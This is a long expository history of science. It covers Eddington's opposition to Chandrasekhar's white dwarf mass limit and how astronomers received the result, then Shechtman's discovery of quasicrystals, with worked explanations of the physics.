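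Squeezing the box shortens every wave, so each electron's momentum rises in proportion to 1/L. A fast electron's energy is proportional to its momentum, so the total energy of the gas is also proportional to 1/L, or to V^(−1/3), where V is the volume. Pressure is the rate at which the energy rises as the volume falls, so it is proportional to V^(−4/3). This is the 4/3 law, on which the limiting mass depends, and its derivation uses standing waves throughout.

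Eddington answered in the next volume of the journal. He agreed that experiments had "abundantly verified" the exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from sharing a state, for electrons in an atom. He also agreed that some generalisation of it must hold for large assemblies of particles. But he rejected the one Møller and Chandrasekhar had assumed, saying that it conflicted with the uncertainty principle. According to Shaviv, nobody else doubted that the exclusion principle held in stars, and Eddington was contradicting his own statements of 1916 about applying the laws of physics found on Earth to stars. Eddington also wanted to keep Fowler's formula, which itself applies the principle to all the electrons in a star. He therefore needed a generalisation that preserved the 5/3 law but got rid of the 4/3 law.

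Chandrasekhar asked Rudolf Peierls, a leading nuclear physicist, to write a further note, which came out in 1936. Eddington had suggested that the behaviour of the gas might depend on the shape of the space enclosing it. Peierls proved that the relation between pressure and density is the same whatever the shape, and remarked that the matter was so simple it hardly needed discussion. The walls of a container affect the number of electron states only within a layer about one wavelength thick. An electron with momentum mc, typical of a white dwarf, has a wavelength of about 2.4 × 10^−12 metres, so even in a box one metre across, the shape can change the number of states by only a few parts in a trillion.

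Eddington later recast his objection as a complaint about how quantum physicists used the Lorentz transformation, which converts one observer's measurements into those of an observer moving past them. Dirac, Peierls and the young theorist Maurice Pryce answered in a paper submitted in 1941 and published in 1942. They wrote that the objection seemed to rest mainly on a misunderstanding and that the usual practice was "quite consistent". A gas in a container is at rest for one observer and moving for another, so the two observers describe it differently. Relativity requires only that they use the same laws.

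### What Eddington had right

Some of Eddington's doubts about dense matter were reasonable. In a 1940 paper on white dwarfs he complained that physicists used "blind extrapolation" to apply formulas outside the conditions under which they had established them. The far end of Chandrasekhar's curve was such an extrapolation, and no real star reaches it. According to *Electron Captures and Stability of White Dwarfs*, the French physicist Evry Schatzman showed in 1956 that the capture of electrons by nuclei limits the density at the centre, so the heaviest white dwarf has a finite radius.

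The assumption that electrons move freely was also an approximation. Nuclei attract electrons, and according to *On the Critical Mass* this attraction is not negligible at the densities of stable white dwarfs. For heavy nuclei it becomes negligible only above about 10^7 grams per cubic centimetre. Chandrasekhar had left the attraction out, and its effect would have been difficult to calculate in the 1930s.

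Neither correction helps Eddington, because electron capture and the attraction both lower the pressure and so make the maximum mass slightly smaller. He also extrapolated more boldly than the people he criticised, since Fowler had derived the law for slow electrons and Eddington extended it to all densities.

### Paris, Harvard and the official reports

In July 1935 Eddington spoke for an hour at the Paris assembly of the International Astronomical Union and, as Chandrasekhar recalled it, made a joke of Chandrasekhar's work. Russell refused to let him reply, but McCrea's published report of the session shows that Chandrasekhar did speak there on other subjects.

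Eddington was also president of the Union's commission on the constitution of the stars, and wrote its reports. In *Commission de la Constitution des Etoiles* (1935), he wrote that the commission had found no opportunity to act collectively in three years, and that the relativistic formula was "unsound" and the ordinary one correct. He presented this view of the formulas as his own, but it appeared in the report of a commission whose members included Fowler, Milne and Russell. Chandrasekhar had also joined by the next report, in 1938. In it, Eddington called the relativistic formula "altogether fallacious" and did not mention that Møller, Chandrasekhar and Peierls had answered him.

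Eddington lectured at Harvard University's tercentenary celebrations in 1936 and told the audience that Chandrasekhar had put the stars back in "precisely the same difficulty from which Fowler had rescued them". He said that small stars could cool and go dark, but a star above a certain mass had to go on radiating and contracting "until heaven knows what becomes of it". He added that Chandrasekhar seemed to like the stars to behave that way, but he himself called it "stellar buffoonery".

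Eddington misdescribed the problem in the lecture. In 1926 the puzzle had been that a white dwarf might not have enough energy left to reach a cold state. A star above the limiting mass has no cold state to reach, and gravity supplies it with energy for as long as it contracts. He was also unfair to say that Chandrasekhar liked the idea, since Chandrasekhar had suggested in print that heavy stars escape this fate by losing mass. But the lecture shows how Eddington reasoned. He said that the behaviour of the stars was enough by itself to show that something was wrong with the formula, and he had decided this before he found an error in it.

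### The evening with Pryce and Dirac

Møller and Chandrasekhar had admitted in print that they could not follow Eddington's arguments, so he could fairly say that they had not refuted those arguments.

Pryce dealt with this in the summer of 1939. Chandrasekhar, who had moved to the United States in 1937, was passing through Cambridge and dined in college with Eddington, Dirac and Pryce. Afterwards they went to Pryce's room, where Pryce set out Eddington's argument in his own words so that Eddington could be sure Pryce understood it. Eddington agreed that the account was entirely fair and accurate, and asked what there was to argue about. Pryce asked Dirac whether he agreed with any of it. Dirac said no, and Pryce said he did not either.

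Eddington got up, walked back and forth and said, "This matter is not for joking!" He then found fault with the summary he had just approved and talked for about an hour. According to Chandrasekhar, whose description MacTutor reproduces, it was the only time he saw Eddington really angry. The next day Eddington told Chandrasekhar he was disappointed that Dirac did not understand the implications of his own relativistic theory of the electron.

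Chandrasekhar is the only source for this evening, and he was a party to the quarrel. If his account is right, the physicists did not reject Eddington's argument out of misunderstanding. Eddington had approved Pryce's version of it, and Dirac, who had created the relativistic theory of the electron, accepted none of it.

The two men clashed in public again that July, at a small conference in Paris on white dwarfs and exploding stars. Chandrasekhar told Weart that Gerard Kuiper, an astronomer who observed white dwarfs, asked Eddington how an observer could decide between the two theories. Eddington replied that there were not two theories. Chandrasekhar stood up and objected that Dirac and others had just rejected Eddington's view in Cambridge, and Russell, who was again chairing, closed the discussion. At the lunch that followed, Eddington told Chandrasekhar he hoped he had not hurt him.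 Chandrasekhar asked whether Eddington had changed his mind. Eddington said no, so Chandrasekhar asked what he was sorry about, and Eddington walked away. They never spoke again, though they exchanged friendly letters until Eddington died.

### Why he had encouraged Stoner

Any explanation of Eddington's motives has to account for his earlier treatment of Stoner. According to Nauenberg, before he ridiculed the formula, Eddington encouraged Stoner to work out what it implied for the structure of stars. Shaviv notes that Stoner thanked Eddington for proposing the problem of "upper limits".

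The "upper limits" were probably limits on the temperature and density inside a star. Eddington had calculated some in 1931 and hoped they would help in "curbing riotous speculations" about still hotter and denser matter. The phrase was aimed at Milne, and it comes at the end of Eddington's paper, just above the opening of Chandrasekhar's *The Dissociation Formula according to the Relativistic Statistics*. So in 1932 Stoner was working on a question that interested Eddington because of his quarrel with Milne. Stoner also did not discuss what happens to a star above the limiting mass.

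Chandrasekhar's complete theory made that question hard to avoid. At the January meeting Eddington remarked that Chandrasekhar had obtained the result before but had now rubbed it in. This suggests that Eddington turned against the formula when he saw clearly what it implied for heavy stars. His objection extended beyond Chandrasekhar, and by 1939 he was rejecting the formula under the name "Stoner–Anderson".

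### The proposed motives

Chandrasekhar's explanation was that Eddington had made up his mind how nature must behave. He told Weart that Eddington assumed every star has some state in which it can come to rest once it cools. Fowler's formula provided such a state for every star, but the relativistic formula did not. This is the best supported of the proposed explanations, because it fits Eddington's statements in 1935 and 1936 and also accounts for his tolerance of Stoner.

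The MacTutor article suggests another motive, Eddington's "fundamental theory". In it he tried to unify relativity and quantum theory and to derive simple numerical relations between the constants of physics. On the day after the argument in Pryce's room, Chandrasekhar asked how much of this theory depended on his ideas about relativistic degeneracy, and Eddington replied, "Why, all of it!" This reply is strong evidence of his motive in 1939, and probably explains why he was so angry that evening. It is weaker evidence for 1935, because Eddington had begun this work by about 1930 and it did not stop him from helping Stoner. He may have first rejected the formula because of the heavy stars and then built the rejection into his theory, which made it hard to give up.

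The physicist Werner Israel proposes a more technical cause, the unorthodox definition of a particle in Eddington's *The Mathematical Theory of Relativity* (1923). Israel thinks this definition set Eddington against the relativistic formula even before he considered its consequences. The definition may have shaped the argument he eventually made. But Eddington passed Stoner's tables of relativistic pressure to the Society nine years after publishing it, so it can hardly be why he turned against the formula in 1935.

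Eddington habitually mocked his colleagues. At a meeting in 1929, according to MacTutor, he dismissed a paper by Milne that he admitted he had not read, saying it would be absurd to pretend that Milne had "the remotest chance of being right". Milne replied in kind the next year, writing that Eddington had dug a valuable trench into unknown territory, had hit a rock, and would find the country quite different if he made the effort to climb out. Chandrasekhar told Weart a similar story about the British astrophysicist James Jeans. Eddington saw the title of a paper that Jeans was about to give on the viscosity of radiation, worked out the formula and sent it to Jeans on a postcard. This habit explains the tone of Eddington's attack on Chandrasekhar, but not why he thought Chandrasekhar was wrong.

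Race is harder to assess. *Asteroseismology across the HR diagram* (2022), a review of research on pulsating stars, includes the remark that the dispute "appeared to have overtones" of age, authority, race and nationality, since it took place in the time of the British Empire. Chandrasekhar is reported to have suspected that race played a part, but when he discussed Eddington's reasons with Weart in 1977, he blamed preconceived ideas and spoke of Eddington with affection. The suspicion is understandable, because Eddington had encouraged Stoner, an Englishman, in his use of the same formula. However, the question of heavy stars explains the difference in treatment at least as well, and Eddington was just as rude to Milne, an English professor at Oxford. Prejudice could still have made it easier for Eddington to ridicule a young Indian in public, or for the audience to laugh, but the accounts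 of the meeting do not settle whether it did.

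## How astronomers received Chandrasekhar's result

In popular accounts, Eddington's ridicule held back the study of collapsed stars for decades. According to a New York Times review of the historian Arthur Miller's 2005 book on the dispute, Chandrasekhar waited five decades for vindication, until he won a Nobel Prize. Miller claims that the clash "hindered progress in astrophysics for nearly half a century", as quoted in another review, BellaOnline's *Empire of the Stars*. He argues that Eddington encouraged conservative British astrophysicists to refuse to consider that a star might collapse to nothing.

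### The case for the familiar story

McCrea admitted in a 1979 letter that he let the argument pass because it satisfied Eddington, which is strong evidence that Eddington's reputation swayed people. He also said he had seemed to feel instinctively that Eddington might be right. He was recalling a meeting 44 years earlier, but he had no reason to invent a story that does him no credit.

Chandrasekhar remembered much the same reaction from others. He told Weart that people came up to him after the January 1935 meeting and said "Too bad", meaning it was a pity he was wrong. Milne, who had nearly accepted the limit the previous autumn, told him at Paddington Station that evening that he felt in his bones Eddington was right. Chandrasekhar replied that he wished Milne felt it elsewhere. He also remembered suggesting that astronomers call white dwarfs "degenerate stars", since some were no longer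 white. They refused because the name would imply that they accepted his theory.

Eddington's standing among astronomers was exceptional. Before its 1936 celebrations, Harvard asked American astronomers to rank their colleagues for honorary degrees. Harlow Shapley, the director of Harvard's observatory, told Chandrasekhar that Eddington came first on every list. One list had thirty dots between Eddington and Jeans, who came second.

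Russell's refusal to let Chandrasekhar reply in Paris is also consistent with this account, since Russell was the leading American astronomer. Chandrasekhar remembered having to accept "the pitiful glances of the audience".

Letters from 1935 are better evidence than these memories. Soon after the January meeting, Chandrasekhar wrote to Leon Rosenfeld, a Belgian physicist who worked with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, predicting "a long period of stress and confusion" and asking whether Bohr could make an authoritative pronouncement. According to MacTutor, Rosenfeld answered that he and Bohr were "absolutely unable to see any meaning in Eddington's statements" and that the question seemed quite simple. Chandrasekhar then sent them Eddington's manuscript, and they passed it on to Wolfgang Pauli. Bohr and Pauli both agreed with Chandrasekhar but would not enter the dispute, saying they were too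 busy.

Chandrasekhar had asked Bohr to set his authority against Eddington's, with good reason, since most astronomers could not judge the physics and Bohr could. Because Bohr stayed silent, astronomers heard Eddington's opinion but not that of the physicists best qualified to correct him. Fowler was nearly as quiet. Wali (2006), in *Empire of the Stars*, a review of Miller's book, recounts that Fowler told Chandrasekhar the morning after the meeting not to worry, because Eddington was wrong. Yet the footnote in Fowler's 1936 textbook reports Eddington's objection without disputing it.

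The physicists may have kept quiet more out of indifference than deference. Chandrasekhar told Weart that their attitude to astronomers bordered on contempt, though he wondered whether that was too strong a word. In 1932 or 1933 Bohr had told him that nobody could have a rational theory of the stars without knowing where the Sun's energy came from. A physicist who thought this had little reason to spend time on a quarrel about white dwarfs. Peierls and Møller did help, but their short technical replies settled the matter mainly for people who could already follow the argument.

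### What astronomers published

In 2011, Nauenberg disputed the claim that Chandrasekhar had received little recognition, relying on a 2010 study by François Wesemael, an astrophysicist who worked on white dwarfs. Wesemael reviewed what astronomers had written about Chandrasekhar's theory and concluded that they had received it "if anything, rather favourably". Where support seemed lacking, he thought the main reason was that no observation could yet distinguish between the two theories.

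Wesemael also qualified the story about Paris, where Wali's biography leaves the impression that Russell gagged Chandrasekhar. According to McCrea's report in *The Observatory*, Chandrasekhar spoke there about some curves he had recently calculated, the creation of pairs of positive and negative electrons inside massive stars, and the need for better measurements of such stars' masses. The report describes his contribution in the same terms as those of Russell and Shapley. Wesemael infers that he spoke at some length, and that this may have been one reason Russell did not want to give him more time. That is a guess, and it does not make the refusal fair, because Chandrasekhar had not spoken on the subject Eddington had attacked him on.

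Russell did not refuse because he thought Eddington was right. Nauenberg says that Russell evaluated Chandrasekhar's theory positively within four months of its presentation, which would be before the Paris meeting in July. Russell also discussed white dwarfs in his regular *Scientific American* astronomy column in 1935. His biographer, David DeVorkin, notes that he preferred to settle conflicts in private. Chandrasekhar later took a similar approach as editor of the *Astrophysical Journal*, advising that the best response to a misguided paper was to ignore it.

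In 1935 Gerard Kuiper, who had found several new white dwarfs, concluded that the faint star AC +70°8247 strongly favoured Chandrasekhar's formula over Eddington's. He described it as the smallest star known, and the two formulas differ most for very small stars. A white dwarf with a radius of about 4,100 kilometres would have ten times the Sun's mass by Eddington's formula, but only about 1.2 times by Chandrasekhar's. Kuiper could not measure the star's mass because it has no companion, so his argument depended on its estimated radius and on how unlikely the enormous mass implied by Eddington's formula seemed.

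Other specialists took up the theory within a few years. The German physicist Friedrich Hund covered it in a 1936 review of matter at very high pressure, and the Danish astronomer Bengt Strömgren covered it in a 1937 review of stellar structure and evolution. Chandrasekhar's 1939 textbook, *An Introduction to the Study of Stellar Structure*, set out the whole theory. Strömgren called it a very valuable handbook, and the Belgian astrophysicist Paul Ledoux thought it deserved comparison with the books of Eddington and Jeans.

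The letters and the publications are compatible because they come from different people in different situations. Listeners at a meeting had to react at once to a technical argument, and many of them relied on Eddington. The astronomers who later wrote about white dwarfs had studied the question, and they mostly sided with Chandrasekhar or treated his theory as the better of the two. But Wesemael's method misses astronomers who believed Eddington and never wrote about white dwarfs. Nauenberg himself had put more weight on Eddington's prestige in his earlier article on Stoner.

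### Why observation could not decide

Eddington opened his 1926 book by warning against trusting scientific inference very far when it becomes "divorced from opportunity for observational test", a passage quoted in *Asteroseismology across the HR diagram*. In 1935, astronomers could not test either theory of white dwarfs by observation. They needed a star's composition, as well as its mass and radius measured independently of either theory.

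Astronomers can measure a star's mass directly from its orbit with a companion star. Only two of the known white dwarfs, the companion of Sirius and 40 Eridani B, had masses measured this way. Astronomers calculated the radius from the star's brightness and surface temperature. Hotter surfaces shine far more intensely, so the inferred radius is inversely proportional to the square of the temperature. If the estimated temperature is 30% too low, the inferred radius is about twice the true value.

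In 1926 Eddington gave the radius of Sirius's companion as about 19,000 kilometres, more than three times the modern figure. A measurement by the American astronomer Walter Adams seemed to confirm this figure. Light loses energy as it escapes a star's gravity, which shifts its spectral lines towards the red by an amount proportional to the star's mass divided by its radius. In 1925 Adams reported a shift that happened to match Eddington's prediction, but the true shift is about four times as large.

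Astronomers could also calculate a mass from the redshift, but only by assuming a radius. Chandrasekhar's 1939 book gave van Maanen's star, a solitary white dwarf, 3.4 times the Sun's mass, which was higher than Kuiper's values of 1.9 to 2.6 because Chandrasekhar assumed a larger radius. A single star's redshift is also hard to separate from the effect of its motion away from the Earth. All these values were well above the limit of 1.4 solar masses, so anyone who accepted them could have cited them against Chandrasekhar.

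Astronomers could not decisively test the two theories against observations, partly because the composition of white dwarfs was uncertain. Chandrasekhar's limit for a star of pure hydrogen is 5.7 times the Sun's mass, four times the limit for helium. Eddington's formula also depended on composition, giving a hydrogen star about three times the radius of a helium star of the same mass. Supporters of either theory could therefore fit a wide range of measurements by choosing how much hydrogen a star contained. In a 1939 paper on the hydrogen content of white dwarfs, Eddington named only three stars with "more or less satisfactory" data.

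Chandrasekhar saw that the observations would not settle the matter, so he argued instead in his 1939 book that the theory followed from a part of quantum mechanics that laboratory experiments had already confirmed. The argument was sound, but it was more persuasive to physicists than to astronomers who had learned from Eddington to distrust untested inference. At the 1939 Paris conference on white dwarfs, every participant except Eddington, Chandrasekhar and the organiser was an astronomer in the traditional sense.

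Some of the later evidence for Chandrasekhar's theory was circular. Since few white dwarfs had measured masses, astronomers often estimated a star's radius and read its mass off Chandrasekhar's mass-radius curve. A star whose mass is found this way lies on the curve whether or not the theory is true. Schatzman explained this in his 1958 book *White Dwarfs*, saying that every mass in the literature except those of the companion of Sirius and 40 Eridani B came from the theory. Yet later in the book he used some of the masses derived from theory to compare the theory with observation. Donald Menzel and two colleagues made the same mistake in a 1963 textbook, using two fewer stars. Willem Luyten, who had discovered many of the known white dwarfs, mocked the practice in print that year.

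By 1965, when the British astrophysicist Leon Mestel reviewed Chandrasekhar's theory for a standard series on the stars, the measurements were not much better than in 1935, but astronomers treated the theory as established. Wesemael compares this to general relativity, which physicists also accepted before 1960 on little observational evidence because it fitted so well with the rest of physics. As late as 1985, the astronomer Jesse Greenstein and two colleagues hoped that a better redshift for the companion of Sirius would confirm the theoretical value, "even though that theory needs no such confirmation".

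Wali wrote in 1982 that every measured white dwarf mass fell neatly on Chandrasekhar's curve, a claim Wesemael calls wildly optimistic. In 1996 astronomers still hoped that the Hipparcos satellite would improve the measurements. The companion of Sirius now provides a clear test, with about 1.02 times the Sun's mass and a radius of about 5,600 kilometres. For a star of that mass without hydrogen, Chandrasekhar's theory gives a radius of about 5,500 kilometres and Eddington's formula about 8,700.

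### The formula, the limit and the collapse

Scientists accepted the relativistic pressure formula, the limiting mass, and the collapse of heavier stars at different times, and the claim of a decades-long delay conflates the three.

Physicists who worked through the formula put up little resistance to it. Carl Eckart, an American physicist, refereed Chandrasekhar's first paper on the limit for the *Astrophysical Journal* and at first rejected it because he thought the formula was wrong. After Chandrasekhar sent a proof, Eckart withdrew the objection and wrote that it was "a rather remarkable thing that this equation is true". This was some four years before the meeting with Eddington. Rosenfeld and Bohr found the question simple in 1935.

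Astronomers took a few years longer, and some doubts persisted. Letters between the physicist Erwin Schrödinger and the cosmologist Georges Lemaître suggest that the matter was not quite settled in 1950, and Eddington's biographer, Vibert Douglas, described it as still under debate in 1956. One of Eddington's objections, about whether electrons in such dense matter move freely, had gone largely unanswered. In 1953 Schatzman asked the American physicist David Bohm, an expert on dense electron gases, to help him address it. People used the formula despite these doubts. In 1940, for example, Robert Marshak used Chandrasekhar's models to calculate the temperature inside white dwarfs.

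The limiting mass follows mathematically from the formula, so anyone who accepted the formula had to accept the limit. In 1941 the physicists George Gamow and Mario Schoenberg published a theory of stellar collapse in which a star's fate depends on whether it is heavier than the "critical" mass. Eddington still denied that any such mass existed. So his opposition delayed specialists' acceptance of the limit by about six years at most.

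Astronomers did not yet accept that a heavy star would collapse completely. Gamow and Schoenberg thought that a star above the critical mass would drive off material until what remained was below it. Chandrasekhar had suggested the same in 1935, so his followers could accept the limit without believing in anything like a black hole. According to MacTutor, nobody seriously challenged this idea until the 1960s. In 1963 the astrophysicists Fred Hoyle, William Fowler, Geoffrey Burbidge and Margaret Burbidge called it "no more than superstition".

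Astronomers now know that a star of up to about eight solar masses usually sheds enough material to end as a white dwarf. But no law of physics guarantees this, and heavier stars often leave neutron stars or black holes.

Eddington may have made complete collapse seem ridiculous, but there is little evidence that he was the main reason for the longer delay in accepting black holes. In 1939 Robert Oppenheimer and his student Hartland Snyder used general relativity to show that a sufficiently heavy star without fuel would keep contracting. They worked in California and published in the main American physics journal, and Eddington did not stop them. Few people followed up their paper, but general relativity then had little contact with observation and attracted few physicists. In a letter to Physics Today (2006), the physicist D. C. V. Mallik argued that before scientists could accept black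 holes, they needed a better understanding of supernovae, the discovery that stars lose mass, X-ray astronomy, and the discovery of pulsars, which turned out to be rotating neutron stars. He concluded that Eddington "did not delay anything". That is too strong, because some astronomers deferred to Eddington in 1935, but it is close to right about black holes.

The best argument for a longer delay is that Chandrasekhar, who was probably the person best placed to work out what happens above the limit, left the subject. It is impossible to know whether he would have arrived at the idea of complete collapse before Oppenheimer and Snyder. But he had suggested in print that heavy stars escape it, and he told Weart that he had been too diffident to conclude in 1931 that the limit required new physics.

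### What it cost Chandrasekhar

In 1938 Chandrasekhar decided that it was no good fighting all the time, and that he would state his views in a book and leave the subject. He finished the book by the end of that year, so his last public clash with Eddington, in July 1939, cannot have prompted the decision. He moved on to the motions of stars in clusters and galaxies, and for the rest of his career he would master a field, write a book about it and move to another field. Trimble thinks the controversy contributed to the change of subject, and that Eddington may even have pushed him in the most productive direction.

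Chandrasekhar was able to stay in astronomy. In March 1936, fourteen months after the meeting, he lectured on white dwarfs at the University of Chicago's Yerkes Observatory, and the university's president personally offered him a post. He told Kevin Krisciunas in a 1987 interview that he also had an offer from Harvard. Eddington and Fowler advised him to choose Chicago. Kuiper had first suggested him to the observatory's director, Otto Struve, who had shown interest in his white dwarf theory as early as 1934.

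It is less clear whether he could have stayed in England. In *Creating the measure of Chandrasekhar's life*, a reply to Wali's review, Miller (2006) says positions were available and quotes a 1936 letter in which Chandrasekhar told his father there was "some prejudice" against giving Indians a definite appointment at Cambridge. Wali replied that Chandrasekhar had not sought a position there and that, as far as Wali knew, there were none. If the letter is accurate, prejudice may have harmed Chandrasekhar more in England than Eddington's opinion of his formula did.

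Miller and Wali also disagree about the personal cost. Miller thinks that Chandrasekhar never recovered, and quotes a diary entry from the 1970s in which Chandrasekhar remembered seeing Eddington in a Cambridge street, looking confident and serene. Chandrasekhar wrote that he now had all the honours Eddington had held then, but "in my heart I have none of the serenity". The entry does not mention the dispute, and it describes a day at least three years before the meeting. Wali, who had discussed the entry with Chandrasekhar, thought his unhappiness had little or nothing to do with Eddington. In March 1935, two months after the meeting, Chandrasekhar wrote to his friend, the physicist K. S. Krishnan, that Fowler, Eddington and Dirac were all "extremely kind and encouraging". But he wrote this before Paris, and he was also trying to persuade Krishnan to come to Cambridge.

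Chandrasekhar shared the 1983 Nobel Prize in Physics with William Fowler, one of the four astrophysicists who had written about superstition twenty years earlier. The prize recognised his theoretical work on the structure and evolution of stars in general. Astronomers had been using the limiting mass for about forty years by then, so the prize's date is a poor guide to when they accepted it. The Royal Society had elected him a fellow in 1944, with support from both Eddington and Milne. The Nobel committee had also been slow to reward work on stars, first doing so in 1967, when it honoured Hans Bethe for explaining how they produce their energy. According to Wali (2010), Chandrasekhar had never considered himself a candidate, because the subjects he chose seldom attracted much scientific attention.

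## How quasicrystals were discovered

### Why fivefold symmetry seemed impossible

The crystallographers who doubted Shechtman had a correct proof that a periodic crystal cannot have fivefold symmetry, whereas Eddington had no proof that every star must reach a state of rest. Fivefold symmetry means that a turn of 72 degrees, a fifth of a circle, leaves the arrangement of atoms unchanged.

In a periodic crystal, certain shifts also leave the arrangement unchanged, such as moving everything along by one repeat. Making two of these shifts in succession amounts to another one, so the sum of two allowed shifts is always an allowed shift. Now suppose that a turn through an angle θ about some axis leaves the crystal unchanged. Among the allowed shifts at right angles to the axis, pick the shortest, of length a. Turn it through θ one way to get one new shift, and through θ the other way to get another.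 Both must be allowed, so their sum must be allowed too. The sideways parts cancel, so the sum lies along the original shift, and its length is

2a cos θ.

Any allowed shift along that line must be a whole number times a, because otherwise subtracting the nearest multiple of a would leave an allowed shift shorter than the shortest one. So 2cos θ must be a whole number. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, 2cos θ can only be 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2. The value 2 means no turn. The others correspond to turns of 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees, or sixfold, fourfold, threefold and twofold symmetry.

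For a turn of 72 degrees, 2cos θ is 0.618, so the sum would be an allowed shift of 0.618a. This contradicts the choice of a as the shortest shift. Repeating the step gives shifts of 0.382a, 0.236a and so on without end, and atoms cannot be that close together. *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2011) makes the same argument with a drawing, in which two parallel fivefold axes generate new ones ever closer together until they fill the plane.

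Quasicrystals do not violate this theorem, because it applies only to periodic solids. According to the Academy, crystallographers had assumed that every well-ordered solid is periodic since 1784, when René-Just Haüy explained the shapes of crystals as stacks of identical blocks. By the 1970s they knew of a few solids in which a periodic structure has a ripple whose wavelength is not a rational multiple of the structure's repeat distance. But they could treat these solids as distorted periodic crystals, and the theorem allowed all their symmetries.

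### Ten spots in a ring

Shechtman was developing aluminium alloys for aerospace, not looking for a new kind of order. He was on sabbatical from the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was paying him for the work. Frank Biancaniello, a technician at the Bureau, made the metals he studied by splashing molten alloy onto a cold, spinning disk, so that it froze before its atoms could settle into their usual arrangement. The disk spun at 6,000 revolutions a minute, according to Physics Today's *Forbidden fivefold symmetry may indicate quasicrystal phase* (1985).

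Shechtman told the story in *Transcript from an interview with Dan Shechtman* (2011), a December interview with Adam Smith of Nobel Media. He had found an unstable compound of aluminium and iron and wanted to compare it with the stable manganese version, so he prepared a series of alloys with more and more manganese. Above about 5% manganese the metal is too brittle to be useful, but his sponsor at DARPA had told him to "run wild". The strange pattern came from the alloy with 25% manganese by weight, or about 14% by number of atoms.

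The grains that produced the diffraction pattern were only about two thousandths of a millimetre across. An electron microscope can record the pattern of a single grain that small, but X-ray diffraction then required a much larger crystal. Passing X-rays through many small grains would have hidden the symmetry, because the grains point in different directions.

On 8 April 1982 Shechtman noticed a grain that scattered electrons so strongly that it looked dark in the ordinary image. Its diffraction pattern showed a ring of ten evenly spaced bright spots. He counted them in both directions and wrote "10 Fold ???" beside plate 1725 in his logbook. He told Hargittai that he said to himself in Hebrew, "There is no such animal," and went into the corridor to tell somebody, but nobody was there, so he returned to the microscope (Hargittai 2024, *Tribute to the support groups in the quasicrystal discovery*).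 The corridor story is his recollection, but the surviving logbook page records the date and the observation.

The diffraction pattern had tenfold symmetry, but the grain had only fivefold symmetry. A thin specimen scatters electrons almost equally in opposite directions, so its diffraction pattern looks the same after a half-turn even if the arrangement of atoms does not. Combining half-turns with the 72-degree turns of a fivefold axis produces 36-degree turns, which give the pattern tenfold symmetry. Shechtman tilted the grain and found more fivefold axes, as well as threefold and twofold ones. An icosahedron, a regular solid with twenty triangular faces, has six fivefold, ten threefold and fifteen twofold axes, all at fixed angles to one another. Academia Europaea's *Dan Shechtman* notes that only icosahedral symmetry could account for the angles he found.

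### The search for twins

For twinning to imitate fivefold symmetry, five ordinary crystals would have to grow outwards from a common centre like slices of a pie, each turned 72 degrees from the next. A beam passing through all five would produce five overlapping ordinary patterns. Shechtman had come across such twins in earlier work, and he told NIST that he wanted to find twins, record them and forget about the matter.

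Shechtman looked for twins with dark-field imaging. In this method, the microscopist blocks every beam leaving the specimen except the one that forms a single diffraction spot, then makes an image from that beam. Only the parts of the specimen that contribute to the spot look bright, so in a twinned grain, spots from different slices should light up different slices. Shechtman made a series of images from different spots, and in Hargittai and Hargittai's *Quasicrystal Discovery* he describes them as almost identical, which meant that the same part of the grain was producing all the spots.

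He also narrowed the beam. If the sample were made of twins, a beam narrower than one slice would pass through only one ordinary crystal and produce an ordinary pattern. But the whole fivefold pattern remained when the beam covered an area 20 nanometres across, according to Physics Today. *Quasicrystals*, Munro's short NIST history, gives the smallest size tested as about 10 nanometres, or roughly 35 atoms in a row. Any twins would have had to be smaller than that.

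The positions of the spots were also evidence against twinning. In an ordinary crystal's pattern, the spots along any line through the centre are evenly spaced. Five twinned crystals would overlay five such patterns, which would still contain the evenly spaced rows. Gratias and Quiquandon (2019) point out in *Discovery of quasicrystals* that Shechtman's pattern has no evenly spaced row in any direction. Its spots form nested pentagons whose sizes grow by the golden ratio, about 1.618. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the images, because a crystal whose atoms repeat only after a very long distance has spots so closely spaced that some will fall near almost any observed position. Pauling later proposed twins of such a crystal.

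Shechtman recalled doing most of these experiments on the first day and the rest within a few days. "I did not know what it was, but I knew what it was not," he told Physics Today. Other microscopists had already seen similar patterns and had attributed them to twinned crystals. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Crystals of golden proportions* (2011), crystallographers returned to their old laboratory notes after 1984, and crystals with eightfold and twelvefold patterns soon appeared.

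### How order without repetition gives sharp spots

A row of atoms in one dimension is enough to show what Shechtman was missing. Take a long interval L and a short interval S, with L 1.618 times as long as S. Start with L, then repeatedly replace every L with LS and every S with L:

L → LS → LSL → LSLLS → LSLLSLSL → …

The numbers of intervals are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The rule fixes every interval, yet the row never repeats. As the row grows, the ratio of long intervals to short ones approaches the golden ratio, τ = (1 + √5)/2, which cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. In a repeating row, the ratio would approach such a fraction, the number of long intervals in one repeat divided by the number of short ones.

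When a wave passes through a row with an atom at each join, each atom scatters it. In any given direction, the wave from each atom lags behind its neighbour's by a number of wavelengths proportional to the distance between them. If all the intervals are equal, the waves reinforce one another wherever the lag per interval is a whole number of wavelengths. This gives evenly spaced spots, each labelled by one whole number.

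In the Fibonacci row, no direction makes the lag a whole number of wavelengths for both intervals, because the ratio of their lengths is irrational, but some directions come close. In one of them, each long interval produces a lag of 3.065 wavelengths, 0.065 more than a whole number, and each short interval produces a lag of 1.894, which is 0.106 less than a whole number. The short interval's error is 1.618 times as large, but long intervals are 1.618 times as common, so the errors cancel on average.

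For a sharp spot, the errors must also balance out all the way along the row. The Fibonacci rule ensures this by spreading the short intervals very evenly, which keeps the running total of the errors within a band 0.17 of a wavelength wide, however long the row is. The waves from a million atoms therefore reinforce one another almost perfectly. If the direction changes slightly, the errors build up along the row and the waves cancel. The longer the row, the smaller the change needed, so a long row gives a very sharp spot.

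Each spot is labelled with two whole numbers, here 3 and 2, the whole numbers closest to the two lags. The spot labelled (h, h′) lies at a distance from the centre proportional to hτ + h′. The table shows this calculation for four spots. Brightness is given relative to a spot for which all the waves are exactly in step.

| Label | Distance from centre | Lag per long interval | Lag per short interval | Brightness |
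|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.618 | 0.724 | 0.447 | 11% |
| (1, 1) | 2.618 | 1.171 | 0.724 | 49% |
| (2, 1) | 4.236 | 1.894 | 1.171 | 77% |
| (3, 2) | 6.854 | 3.065 | 1.894 | 91% |

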